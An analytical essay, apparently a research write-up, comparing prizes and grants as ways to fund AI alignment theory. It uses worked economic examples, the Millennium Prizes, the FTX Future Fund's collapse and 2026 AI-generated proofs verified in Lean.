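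Readers who knew the economics of contests thought that the review by Kudymowa and her coauthors had missed much of it. One listed 16 papers, including work on whether to offer prizes or subsidies, how to get contestants to try different approaches and how much to tell them about their rivals' progress. Another pointed to design choices that the review didn't discuss, such as eliminating entrants in stages. Kudymowa and her coauthors replied that the missing papers were mostly theoretical and that they had wanted evidence from real prizes, which differ greatly from the models. The first reader answered that real prizes might be badly designed. Economists had worked out how to run good auctions long before the US government began to auction radio frequencies in the mid-1990s. The first reader's answer is fair, but neither side could point to much direct evidence about whether entrants would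 have done the work anyway.

### A billion dollars, by the hour

If $5,000 brings in mostly people who already do the work, a far larger sum might bring in others. Karnofsky raised the idea of a $1 billion prize for an important alignment result, though he meant the figure largely as a placeholder. In 2022 Rethink Priorities, which also published Kudymowa's review, estimated that a reasonably successful prize of that size would buy research at about $5,700 an hour. The writer spent about 16 hours on the investigation and warned that it probably contained mistakes. The estimate is still useful because readers can see each of its inputs.

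Rethink Priorities based its estimate on the Millennium Prizes, which the Clay Mathematics Institute created in 2000 by offering $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems. Superlinear, a prize platform, had guessed that people had spent a million hours on one of them, P versus NP, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Rethink Priorities multiplied this by seven to get seven million hours for all the problems over about 20 years. It then imagined that an alignment prize might attract a fortieth as much work, or 175,000 hours, which is half a year's work on the Millennium problems at that rate. One billion dollars divided by 175,000 hours is about $5,700 per hour.

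A million hours is equivalent to 25 people working full time for 20 years, which isn't absurd for P versus NP. But nobody records how many hours mathematicians spend on a problem, and the true number could easily be several times larger or smaller. Multiplying by seven assumes that the other six problems got as much attention, and the factor of one fortieth is the writer's guess.

A more serious problem is that the seven million hours include all the work done on the problems, but a funder wants to know how much work the prizes caused. Mathematicians had been working on P versus NP for almost 30 years before Clay offered money, and on the Riemann hypothesis, another prize problem, since 1859. Grigori Perelman, the first person to solve a Millennium problem, turned down the million dollars. If the prizes caused a tenth of the work, a similar alignment prize would add only 17,500 hours, at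 about $57,000 an hour.

The estimate also errs in the other direction by counting the full $1 billion as spent, when the funder pays only if somebody succeeds. If the chance of that is 10%, the average payout is $100 million, and 17,500 additional hours again cost about $5,700 each. The two corrections cancel only because of the percentages chosen here. With a 1% chance of success, each additional hour would cost about $570. A funder could have no confidence in any of these numbers.

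Rethink Priorities gives a wide range of costs per hour of work. The writer doubted that $1 billion would attract much more work than $100 million. The smaller prize would then cost about $570 an hour, or $710 if it attracted 80% as much work. In an optimistic case, with a quarter of the work that the Millennium Prizes attract, a $1 billion prize would cost $570 an hour and a $100 million prize as little as $57. A salaried researcher who costs $250,000 a year and works 2,000 hours costs $125 an hour. At that rate, $1 billion would pay for 4,000 years of work, compared with about 88 years (175,000 hours) from a prize that cost $5,700 an hour. The people whom that prize attracted would have to be about 46 times as productive as the salaried ones to get as much done.

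One writer argued that the people a large prize attracts might be exceptionally productive, since a small fraction of researchers produces most of the valuable insights and the prize could draw brilliant people from other fields. A colleague, Marie Buhl, was less sure. She pointed out that most entrants would have to come from outside alignment, or the prize would only move existing researchers from one problem to another. People strongly motivated by money may also not be the best researchers, since established computer scientists already earn a good living. The organisers of some earlier safety contests found that people were much more likely to take part when the subject belonged to mainstream research. Waiting until a well-cited paper has set out a problem might therefore attract more entrants than making the prize ten times larger.

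The writer later thought that existing alignment contests would have been a better starting point than the Millennium Prizes. Assuming each entry took 50 hours, the ELK contest cost about $28 an hour and the AI Alignment Prize about $12. If each took five hours, they cost $280 and $120 an hour. But these were small contests whose entrants mostly already followed the field, and many of the hours would have gone into alignment anyway. There is also no reason to expect the number of entrants to grow in proportion to the money. ALTER offered $50,000, nearly as much as the AI Alignment Prize paid across all four rounds, and got one entry.

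### How much of a grant pays for something new

Grants also pay for work that would have happened anyway. Review panels like to see preliminary results, so scientists often propose work they have partly done and spend the money on later work. Challenge Works is right that many difficulties in measuring the effect of prizes apply equally to other ways of funding innovation.

Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, compared applicants for standard US National Institutes of Health research grants between 1980 and 2000 whose scores fell just above or just below the level that won funding. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only about one additional paper over the next five years, an increase of 7%. They suggest that rejected applicants found money elsewhere and continued their research. The postdoctoral study described earlier similarly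 found that narrow winners and narrow losers published the same number of papers.

Azoulay and colleagues found a much larger effect, a 39% increase in papers, for the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's long and flexible appointments. The results don't necessarily conflict, because researchers can replace a lost ordinary grant with another, but few other funders offer years of support that tolerates failure.

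Rejected alignment theorists now have more options than in 2018. Someone whom the Alignment Project turns down can apply to Coefficient Giving or Schmidt Sciences, or take a job at an AI company. Someone who joins a company still works on alignment but may stop doing theory, because the company will probably want work on its own models. So a grant could add little to the number of people working on alignment but a good deal to the number working on theory. The Alignment Project could measure both effects by checking what the applicants it narrowly rejected are working on two years later.

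A grant-maker has the advantage of being able to ask applicants, before it pays, what other money they have and what they will do if it refuses them. Applicants have the same reason to exaggerate that Christiano feared in a prize, but an employment contract or a list of current grants is fairly easy to check. Paying in advance also helps people like Turner and the LessWrong team member, who needed free time more than a reward. Garrabrant and Kosoy seem to have already had the time, and to have needed a reason to finish and publish.

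In the example where two of the five researchers are salaried, a funder who could identify the other three could give each of them $50,000. That would cost $150,000 and raise the chance of a solution by 31 percentage points, the same as the prize, at about $480,000 per additional solution instead of $1.1 million. The saving disappears if the funder can't tell which unsalaried researchers are able, since most of its grants would then go to people with a 1% chance of solving the problem.

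## What distant payoffs do to prizes and grants

In the example of the hundred researchers, the winner has so far been paid as soon as she solves the problem. In alignment theory, finding a proof and having others check it may take a few years, and it may take many more before anyone can tell whether the result made AI systems safer. Wentworth and Lorell now have a proof of their conjecture about natural latents, for instance, but nobody yet knows whether it will help people understand the concepts inside real AI systems.

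An inducement prize for a proof can pay out once the proof exists, but a retroactive award that depends on a result's importance can't pay out until that importance is known.

### Five researchers and a late payment

A researcher who could earn 10% a year on her money values $500,000 in five years at 500,000/1.1⁵, or about $310,000 today. If she also doubts that the funder will pay, she multiplies that sum by the chance q that it will. With a prize R, a wait of t years and a discount rate r, each of n able entrants can expect

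[qR / (1 + r)^t] × (1 − 0.8^n) / n

and enters if this is more than the $50,000 that an attempt costs. If payment is certain and the discount rate is 10%, the wait has the following effect.

| Years until payment | Value today of $500,000 | Able researchers who enter | Chance of a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500,000 | 5 | 67% |
| 3 | $376,000 | 5 | 67% |
| 4 | $342,000 | 4 | 59% |
| 5 | $310,000 | 3 | 49% |
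| 6 | $282,000 | 2 | 36% |
| 7 | $257,000 | 1 | 20% |
| 8 | $233,000 | 0 | 0% |

A delay of up to three years doesn't reduce the number of entrants, because a $500,000 prize is larger than it needs to be. Each further year of delay reduces the number by one. Doubt about payment has the same kind of effect. If payment would be immediate but the researchers see only a 70% chance of getting it, four of them enter, and at 60% only two do. The two effects multiply, so nobody enters for a 70% chance of being paid in five years.

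A retroactive award makes researchers wait longer and adds a condition. Suppose a jury will decide in ten years whether the solution turned out to be important, and everyone puts the chance of that at one in four. The funder would have to promise about $3.9 million to attract all five researchers, each of whom would be staking $50,000 on a 3% chance of winning it. The condition might lead a researcher to choose a better problem if she knew which theorems would matter. If she knows no more about that than the funder does, the condition only adds a risk she can't control.

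### Who gains from paying later

Paying later helps only a funder who earns higher returns than the researcher, which is why Delaney and his reader disagreed about it. To attract all five researchers in the example with a payment five years away, the funder has to promise about $599,000. If its investments also earn 10% a year, it must set aside $372,000 now, the same amount an immediate prize would have needed. If they earn 20%, it needs only $241,000. The investments would have to earn more than 26% a year for waiting five years to double what the money achieves, as Delaney thinks it could.

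Some philanthropists who own shares in AI companies may have earned that much, and a theorist usually can't buy those shares. But she may be living on savings or credit, and so discount the future more steeply than an investor would. If she discounts at 30% a year, the prize would have to be $1.4 million, and a funder earning 20% would have to set aside $555,000. Paying later would then cost the funder more than paying now.

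Investments that grow at 20% a year can also collapse. If researchers think there is a 30% chance that the money will be gone in five years, the funder earning 20% has to set aside $344,000 instead of $241,000 and loses most of its gain from waiting.

### The Future Fund's prize

In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that changed its assumptions about AI, and gave entrants three months. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead put the chance that somebody would develop artificial general intelligence by 2043 at 20%, meaning roughly cheap AI systems that could do any job a person can. The fund would pay $500,000 for published analysis that moved this estimate down to 10% or up to 45%, and more for a larger change. It made similar offers for the chance that somebody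 would develop such systems by 2100 and the chance that people would lose control of them.

To win, an entrant had to change the funder's mind, and the funder would decide whether she had. Beckstead recognised that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit a mistake. The fund therefore arranged for a panel of superforecasters, people with good records of predicting nearer-term events, to review some of the entries and identify anyone who had not won a prize but would have if the panel had been judging.

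FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, before the contest closed, and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead added a note to the announcement, in a personal capacity, that the fund was now very unlikely to pay any prizes. The superforecasters gave entrants some protection against a biased judge, but not against the funder running out of money. The fund had also intended the contest to be one of its "bold and decisive tests of prize-based philanthropy", but the bankruptcy ended the test before it produced a result.

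Beckstead advised entrants to save their work for a contest that Open Philanthropy planned for 2023. Open Philanthropy (2022) agreed to consider anything posted after September 23, 2022, so people who had already published for the Future Fund could still compete. It hoped its much smaller prizes would encourage those who had not yet published to finish and post their work (*Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). An entrant who had given herself a 5% chance of winning $500,000 could expect $25,000 on average, but the same chance at Open Philanthropy's top prize of $50,000 was worth $2,500. People who had spent a few evenings on an entry lost little, while anyone who had left a job to write one lost a lot.

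A grantee is in a better position than a prize contestant when a funder collapses. She loses the instalments that haven't arrived, but the money she has already received has paid for work. Creditors sometimes try to recover recent payments, however.

Probably few entrants in September 2022 thought the chance of a collapse was anywhere near 30%, so the danger can't have put many people off. But the collapse makes it harder for later funders to attract researchers. A theorist who remembers the Future Fund may give a new and little-known foundation a 70% chance of paying where she would once have assumed 95%, and in the example that is enough to lose one of the five researchers.

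### A prize that has lasted since 2000

The financier Landon Clay, who co-founded the Clay Mathematics Institute, set aside $7 million for the Millennium Prizes in 2000, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). The prize money, $1 million for each problem, has therefore existed from the start. The institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) gives the current terms, which the board approved in 2018.

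Solvers cannot submit solutions to the institute directly. They must publish in a refereed journal of worldwide repute, or in another outlet that the institute accepts on expert advice. At least two years must then pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept the solution. As evidence of acceptance, the institute may look at articles, conferences and awards that deal with the solution. If it decides to go further, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts on the problem, and decides after they report. The winner receives the money within 90 days of hearing of the award.

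The rules also cover several cases that a funder of alignment theory would meet. For two of the problems, P versus NP and the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, an answer in either direction can win. A counterexample to one of the others can win if it settles the problem. If it only forces mathematicians to restate the problem, the institute may pay a smaller award from other funds. Wentworth and Lorell left that choice open in their bounty. The institute can also divide a prize with whoever did earlier work on which the solution crucially depends.

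In other respects the institute promises very little. It alone interprets the rules and may change them. It decides whether a solution is complete and whether anyone has won, keeps its deliberations secret for 50 years unless it agrees otherwise, and owes the solver no explanation. Mathematicians seem to trust it anyway, because it has the money and would badly damage its reputation by refusing to pay for a proof that the whole profession had accepted. A small alignment funder couldn't count on the same trust, because perhaps a dozen people would notice if it treated a theorist unfairly.

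The institute has awarded only one Millennium Prize so far, for Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture. He put the proof online in 2002, and the award came in 2010, according to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems?* (2026). To a researcher who discounts at 10% a year, $1 million paid seven years after she finishes a proof is worth about $513,000 on the day she finishes it. The prize has also stayed at $1 million since 2000, while American prices have nearly doubled. A funder who wants a prize to stand for decades should let it grow with prices or with the fund's investments.

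Slowness matters less to the Clay Mathematics Institute than it would to a funder of alignment research. The institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) lists three purposes for the prizes: to show the public that mathematics still has important open problems, to emphasise the value of working on the hardest ones, and to recognise historic achievements. None of them requires a proof by a particular date. The institute called its process "deliberately unhurried" in the announcement and defended the slow pace again in December 2026, after people had claimed AI-assisted solutions to two of the problems.

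Waiting protects a funder from paying for mistakes only if somebody chooses to read the proof closely. Under a two-year rule, nobody would have paid for Wentworth and Lorell's flawed first proof, because two people did read it closely. The institute can rely on mathematicians everywhere to examine a claim about the Riemann hypothesis, but a theorem about AI honesty might pass the test because nobody read it for two years.

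An alignment funder would do better to pay experts to read proofs. At $50 an hour, two experts who each spent 40 hours on a proof would cost $4,000, and they might finish in three months. A three-month wait reduces the value of a $500,000 prize to the winner by about $12,000, compared with about $87,000 for a two-year wait.

### If advanced AI comes soon

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by decades. One reader of the Future Fund's announcement thought its 20% chance of advanced AI by 2043 should be at least 50%. Apart from ordinary impatience, a person's forecast affects how much she values a late payment. If AI makes everybody rich or kills everybody, a prize that comes afterwards does her little good. The essay on interest rates that won Open Philanthropy's contest is based on this reasoning.

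Suppose a prize is certain to pay $500,000 in two years, but the money is worth nothing to the winner if advanced AI has arrived by then. If the researchers think advanced AI has an even chance of arriving within 20 years, the prize is worth $386,000 to each of them today and all five enter. If they think it has an even chance of arriving within three years, the prize is worth $260,000 and only one enters. Both figures assume that the chance of arrival is the same every year. Few people would value the money at exactly zero, so this example overstates the effect, but even a smaller discount could lead a researcher to prefer a salary now.

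The funder also has to consider whether the result will come before advanced AI does. If a problem takes five years to solve, the chance of that is 84% on the 20-year forecast and 31% on the three-year one. A grant lets people start work as soon as the money arrives, without first having to be persuaded that a distant payment is worth the risk, though it doesn't make the proof itself any quicker. If nobody wins a $500,000 prize in time, the funder still has the money but can no longer use it for the purpose. The same money in grants would have paid for ten attempts, and even the failures might have produced counterexamples that people building AI systems could use.

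A retroactive award can work better if advanced AI is expected soon. If a theorem's importance becomes clear only once advanced AI exists, a jury could judge it in three years under the three-year forecast, and $500,000 paid then is enough to attract all five researchers. If the wait is 20 years, the same award is worth $74,000 today and attracts none of them. The three-year calculation assumes that money still matters after advanced AI arrives, which the researchers in the earlier example doubted. The jury also has to be able to tell that the theorem made the difference.

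Grants depend less than prizes on when the payoff comes, but they require judgements along the way. Suppose a funder supports ten theorists, five of them able, and must decide after a year whom to renew. By then 60% of the able ones and 40% of the others have a promising partial result. If the funder renews only those with a result, it keeps on average three able people and two others. If half of the five new applicants who replace the rest are able, it ends up with 5.5 able people instead of five. This small gain requires dropping two able theorists in the middle of their work, and their replacements may need months to reach the same point. With evidence this weak, a funder should probably renew nearly everyone who has plainly been working.

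Forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon also weaken the threat of losing future grants, and in Maurer and Scotchmer's model this threat is what keeps grantees working. A 20% chance each year that advanced AI will make further grants pointless raises the size of grant needed to keep them working by as much as a 20% chance each year that the funder will close.

Researchers also have less reason to try new methods when time is short. The researcher with two years and a forgiving funder did best by starting with the untested method. If she has only one year, she can expect half a result from the familiar method and about a third of a result from the new one. A funder who expects advanced AI very soon may therefore be right to pay for work that uses familiar methods.

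### Making a late payment believable

A funder can put the prize money in escrow by giving it to a third party, such as a bank, that releases it only on agreed terms. If payment is due in two years, a funder everybody trusts has to offer about $450,000 to attract all five researchers. If the researchers see a 70% chance of payment, the funder has to offer $643,000. Somebody wins about two-thirds of the time, so an honest funder that researchers doubt pays $130,000 more on average.

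But money in escrow usually earns little. At 4% a year, the funder has to deposit $416,000 now. If it could have earned 10% elsewhere, it gives up about $53,000 over the two years, and escrow is clearly worthwhile. If it could have earned 20%, it gives up $149,000 and would do better to offer the larger prize. So the funders who, in Delaney's argument, gain most from paying later also have the strongest reason to avoid escrow.

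Escrow protects entrants from a funder who can't pay, but not from one who can pay and denies that anybody has won. The third party holding the money therefore also needs a judge other than the funder to decide whether someone has won. The Future Fund had a version of independent judging but no escrow. The Clay Mathematics Institute has the money but judges its own contest, which works because mathematicians are watching its decisions.

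An independent administrator, such as a university or a learned society, could provide both protections, because it can hold the money, appoint the judges and outlive the donor. The donor still has to trust the administrator, however. The Paris Academy of Sciences was independent and permanent, but it departed from Baron Montyon's will. The donor can reduce this danger by stating what happens to unclaimed money. If the money goes to another organisation after ten years, for example, the administrator gains nothing by finding that nobody has won.

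A third remedy is to pledge prizes for several years, as the LessWrong team member wanted the AI Alignment Prize to do. A newcomer may need to spend $50,000 worth of time learning a problem before she can make her first serious attempt. If she then becomes one of five able entrants in a yearly $500,000 contest, she gains about $17,000 a year on average after the cost of each attempt. At a 10% discount rate, the contest has to run for four years after she finishes learning for her to recover the $50,000. If she thinks there is a 20% chance each year that the funder will cancel it, the contest has to run for eight years.

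Four more contests would cost the funder about $1.3 million on average. The pledge is also worth much less to someone who expects advanced AI within three years, because most of the contests would come too late for her. A grant that covers the months of learning would probably do more for her.

A funder can also pay part of a prize early. It could pay half of the $500,000 after three months, once two experts have checked the proof, and the rest after two years if nobody has found a flaw. The researcher values this at about $451,000, compared with $413,000 for waiting two years for everything, and a mistake the experts missed would cost the funder only half the prize. The funder could also promise a bonus in ten years if the result proves important. A one-in-four chance of $1 million in ten years is worth about $96,000 to her today, if she believes the funder will still be there to pay it.

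## What cheap AI-written proofs and proposals do to prizes and grants

An alignment funder can afford to pay two experts $4,000 to read each proof if it receives only a few. In 2026, AI systems began to prove famous conjectures, so a prize may now attract more entries than experts can read.

In September, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. The problem is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, so that some tiny part of a smoothly moving fluid reaches infinite speed. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), about 10,000 agents found such a breakdown in 88 hours. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated that the computing cost several million dollars. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a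 proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed.

The prize money doesn't explain OpenAI's work on the Navier-Stokes problem. OpenAI spent several times what it could have won, and The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that it doesn't intend to claim the prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute probably contributed more by making the problem famous and publishing an exact statement of it than by offering the money.

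The institute had paid for neither result by early December. It called the Navier–Stokes problem "apparently" settled but still lists both problems as active, according to MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*. The institute's rules require a two-year wait after publication, and Alpöge had not yet published a readable account in a journal. In International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the institute's president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute hadn't decided whether to pay Alpöge.

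### What a proof checker certifies

Both results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Someone writes a statement and its proof in Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The check works the same way whoever wrote the proof and however ugly it is, so the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) predicts that researchers will be able to trust proofs written by AI systems.

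Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines long. Reading it at one line a second would take more than two years of full-time work, but members of the Lean community certified it in a day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they ran several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. They also worked on an inert copy, in case the original files contained malicious code. Judges of a prize for Lean proofs would need to take the same precaution with strangers' files.

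A checker certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so people still have to confirm that the statement means what mathematicians intended. For the Riemann hypothesis this was easy, because other people had already written the statement for Mathlib, Lean's shared library (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*). Two tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement, so he couldn't have made the proof easier by choosing a convenient wording.

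The Navier–Stokes result shows that a proof can satisfy a prize problem's official description and still miss what many experts had in mind. The description lets an outside force act on the fluid. According to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, most experts leave this force out because they assume it makes no difference. The new proof depends on it, and nobody knows whether the method can work without it. Some mathematicians may therefore say that OpenAI found a loophole. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description, told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled the problem was solved.

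Experts may also have to work out how much of a problem a proof settles. In October, OpenAI announced a construction for the first half of another prize problem, on the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics, and named a group led by David Gross to examine it. The group reported that the construction satisfies the Wightman axioms, a standard list of properties required of such a quantum theory. The second half, a proof that the theory has a positive "mass gap", remains open.

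### Which alignment results a computer could judge

Wentworth and Lorell's conjecture about natural latents uses only standard information theory, so they could have stated it in Lean, a proof checker, and paid for any proof that Lean accepted. Lean would have rejected their own flawed proof before they announced it and closed the bounty. They would also have had to decide at the start how much larger than ε the error could be, which they had left partly open.

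The Alignment Research Center's no-coincidence conjecture is a harder case. Lean would have certified a proof of the worthless first version, and the center doubts that the present version can be proved even if it is true. To reduce the risk of awarding the prize for a worthless proof, a funder could offer a small bounty, before the main prize opens, for any proof of the statement that misses its point. It could also pay for an AI system to look for such proofs.

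The same limit applies to theorems about honesty. A checker could confirm that Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem follows from their definition of an honest answer, but not that the definition fits real AI systems.

Someone who wanted to turn an ELK contest entry into a theorem would have to define mathematically what a trained network knows and what it means to report that in human terms. Anyone who could do this would already have solved much of the problem. Resolution, the new organisation for alignment theory, suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. It also expects its own theories to describe simplified cases, so an experiment could always add confidence to a formal proof.

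AI can still write hundreds of ELK proposals. If the ELK prize had received ten times its 197 proposals, one judge spending two hours on each would have needed nearly two years of full-time work.

### When an attempt costs $1,000

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI published solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten long-standing problems in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for using a model. Willison (2026) takes the figure to mean $2,000 for each problem, and points out that OpenAI didn't say how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If it solved one in twenty, each solution would have cost $40,000.

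Suppose AI reduces the cost of an attempt from $50,000 to $1,000 for each of the hundred researchers in the example and leaves their chances unchanged. With a $500,000 prize, a researcher with a 1% chance would win about $2,200 on average even if everyone enters, so everyone does. The chance of a solution rises from 67% to 87%. But somebody has to judge the entries. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026), which presents a model's attempts at ten research problems, acknowledges that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. If experts charge $2,000 per entry, the cost of judging rises from $10,000 to $200,000.

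The funder can respond by offering a smaller prize. If the prize is below about $163,000, the 95 weaker researchers stay out again and the five able ones still enter. The funder could also give everybody $1,000 to make an attempt.

| How the funder pays | Cost of an attempt | Attempts | Chance of a solution | Average paid to researchers | Cost per solution, expert judges | Cost per solution, free judging by computer |
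|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 prize | $50,000 | 5 | 67% | $336,000 | $515,000 | $500,000 |
| $500,000 prize | $1,000 | 100 | 87% | $437,000 | $729,000 | $500,000 |
| $150,000 prize | $1,000 | 5 | 67% | $101,000 | $165,000 | $150,000 |
| $1,000 grant to everyone | $1,000 | 100 | 87% | $100,000 | $343,000 | $114,000 |

The smaller prize is the cheapest way to get a solution if experts have to judge the entries, because it discourages weak ones. If a computer can judge them, the funder does better to pay for all hundred attempts. The main advantage of a prize is that it deters researchers with poor chances, which matters much less when a poor attempt costs $1,000 and nobody has to read it. So although proof checkers make prizes for formal conjectures easier to run, cheap attempts make grants for them better value. The funder could give the $1,000 as computing credit so that recipients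 couldn't keep the money without making an attempt.

These figures assume that attempts succeed or fail independently. If the 95 weaker researchers all give the problem to the same model, they may all succeed or all fail, and together they would raise the chance of a solution by less than one percentage point. The judges would still have 100 entries to read. Each of the 95 would win only about $50 on average. She would stay out if she knew what the others were doing, but she can't see that. Separate attempts can overlap in practice. For example, the two AI-assisted teams working on fluids both relied on a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had devised.

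Cheap entries can also drive out careful ones. Suppose AI makes attempts cheap only for weaker researchers, while each able researcher still has to spend $50,000 worth of her own time. If all hundred researchers entered for the $500,000 prize, each able one could expect to win only about $46,000. One of the five able researchers would drop out, and the other four would barely break even.

The outcome is worse if the cheap entries are all wrong but look right. Suppose judges mistakenly accept one wrong proof in 200. Each of the 95 bad entries then has an expected payout of about $1,300 from the $500,000 prize, enough to make entering worthwhile, and the judges have a 38% chance of accepting at least one of them. With only the five able entrants, the chance of accepting a wrong proof is about 2%.

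### Fees, limits and machine judges

Not every contest has seen a flood like this. The ARC Prize, a contest for solving grid puzzles, received about as many machine-scored entries in 2025 as in 2024. Paper submissions, which people have to read, rose from 47 to 90, but Chollet and colleagues thought them so good that they added five more prizes.

In May 2025, a newcomer asked the Lean community for help validating a project on the Riemann hypothesis and said that it passed Lean's checks without gaps (Lean community, 2025). A member replied that the community wasn't interested in "AI-generated slop". Eighteen months later, members worked for a day to verify Alpöge's proof. They may have judged both correctly, but people with limited attention will tend to give it to someone with a known employer. This works against the unknown researchers whom prizes are meant to reach. An automatic check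 of the statement and the proof would not take up anyone's attention.

A funder could also charge an entry fee. In the example with $1,000 attempts and a $500,000 prize, a fee of $2,100 would keep out all 95 weaker researchers, since even the first of them to enter could expect to win slightly less than the $3,100 she would spend. The fee would matter little to an able researcher who expects $67,000, unless she has no savings. The funder could refund it to anyone whose entry the judges considered serious.

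But letting the 95 in is sometimes worthwhile. If their chances are real and independent, they raise the chance of a solution by 20 percentage points and cost the funder about $291,000 more in judging and prize money, or about $1.4 million per additional solution. A funder who values a solution at $5 million should let them in.

The AI Alignment Prize limited each person to one entry in its last round. That rule stops one person from sending many variants, but it doesn't limit how many people enter, and anyone can enter again under a friend's name. The ARC Prize doesn't need such a strict limit because a computer marks its entries. Its teams sent an average of about ten each in 2025.

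Requiring a formal proof is the most effective remedy where it is possible, because the entrant does the work of making the entry checkable. OpenAI took 17 more hours, using GPT-6 Astra, to formalise and verify its Navier–Stokes proof. But a funder who pays only for the formal proof may get a theorem that nobody understands. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, describes mathematicians using Lean as a time-stamp to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form others can follow. Tristan Buckmaster, who worked with Alpöge on the equations for frictionless fluids, called the first AI-written proof he received "the most horrendous I have ever read".

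Understanding a proof matters more to an alignment funder than to a mathematician collecting a prize. AI developers will want to know why a guarantee holds, because their systems will never match its assumptions exactly. The funder could pay half of the prize when the checker accepts the proof and the other half when an expert can explain the argument after reading the entrant's account of it.

Delaney raises the possibility that AI systems could later help with judging. If they do, a funder could save scarce experts' time by delaying evaluation. The delay need not put off entrants, since a wait of up to three years lost none in the earlier example. Suppose an AI system screens the hundred entries for $20 each and passes ten to the experts. Judging then costs $22,000 instead of $200,000. If the system wrongly rejects one genuine solution in ten, the chance of a solution falls from 87% to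 84%, and the screening is still worthwhile unless a solution is worth more than about $6 million.

An AI judge could search ELK proposals for counterexamples and a person could check the ones it found, which would eliminate many bad entries. But an entry's survival would be weak evidence that it is sound, particularly if the entrant wrote it with the same model and had already fixed every flaw the model could find. Resolution warns that language models make mistakes, some of them very hard to catch in work that depends on research judgement. A funder who asks an AI system whether a training method makes AI systems honest also has to trust the answer, which is the problem ELK is about.

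An extra prize entry might contain the solution, but an extra grant application only adds to the reading. If a panel spends $200 reading each application, 1,000 applications cost $200,000, nearly as much as the five $50,000 grants it wants to make. AI can help with this reading too, as when Harms used Claude to find applications he had misjudged. But applicants will use the same models to improve their proposals, so the panel may also have to interview them.

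### Computing time or salaries

If a formalised conjecture costs $2,000 to attempt, a funder might prefer to pay for computing time rather than researchers' time. The $50,000 that supports one able researcher in the example would pay for 25 runs. If each run has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 22%, slightly better than her 20%. But if experts have to read every result at $2,000 each, the 25 runs cost $100,000 in total, and funding the researcher is better value.

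In The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, the mathematician Hannah Fry asks how anyone can justify funding a university department if AI can advance knowledge faster and more cheaply. The history of the Navier–Stokes proof suggests an answer. Most people working on the equations simulated fluids on a computer and then bounded the errors. In his 2021 doctoral dissertation, supervised by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa developed a method that didn't use computers. By 2023 the two had proved that the frictionless equations can break down under a badly behaved force. A grant that paid only for computing would have given them nothing, and without their method the 10,000 agents would have had a much harder problem.

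OpenAI acknowledges that rumours of Buckmaster and Alpöge's progress inspired its own attempt. Buckmaster and Alpöge then published sooner than they had planned, and Buckmaster apologised for the quality of one of the papers. The parties disagree about much of what happened. But if a rival with more computing power can finish a problem in a few days, competitors for a prize have even more reason to keep partial results secret, and a salary looks safer than a prize to the person who has the first idea.

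Resolution wants $100 million to $150 million at first to pay for both people and computing. It says that most of its expected impact depends on successful automation, which takes many tokens. It aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, who would cost $10 million to $20 million a year at $250,000 each, so a large part of the money is presumably for computing. Its founders think that today's models lack the best researchers' judgement about which theorems to prove.

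A grant for computing may not buy the best models, because both OpenAI and Alpöge used versions that the public couldn't get. Resolution expects that AI companies may refuse such access to outside organisations that lack strong security. OpenAI has offered 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free use of its best ChatGPT models, which makes small computing grants less necessary but doesn't give outsiders the same access as its own staff. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) names open access to research tools as one of the questions the result raises.

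An open prize for a formalised conjecture could therefore go to an AI company that doesn't need the money or the encouragement. Delaney suggests that prizes for the best alignment papers could exclude work done inside the leading AI companies, since cash motivates independent researchers more. Applied to a conjecture prize, that rule would exclude the entrants most likely to settle the conjecture. A funder who only wants the answer could first ask an AI company to try the conjecture, which might cost less than writing the prize rules.
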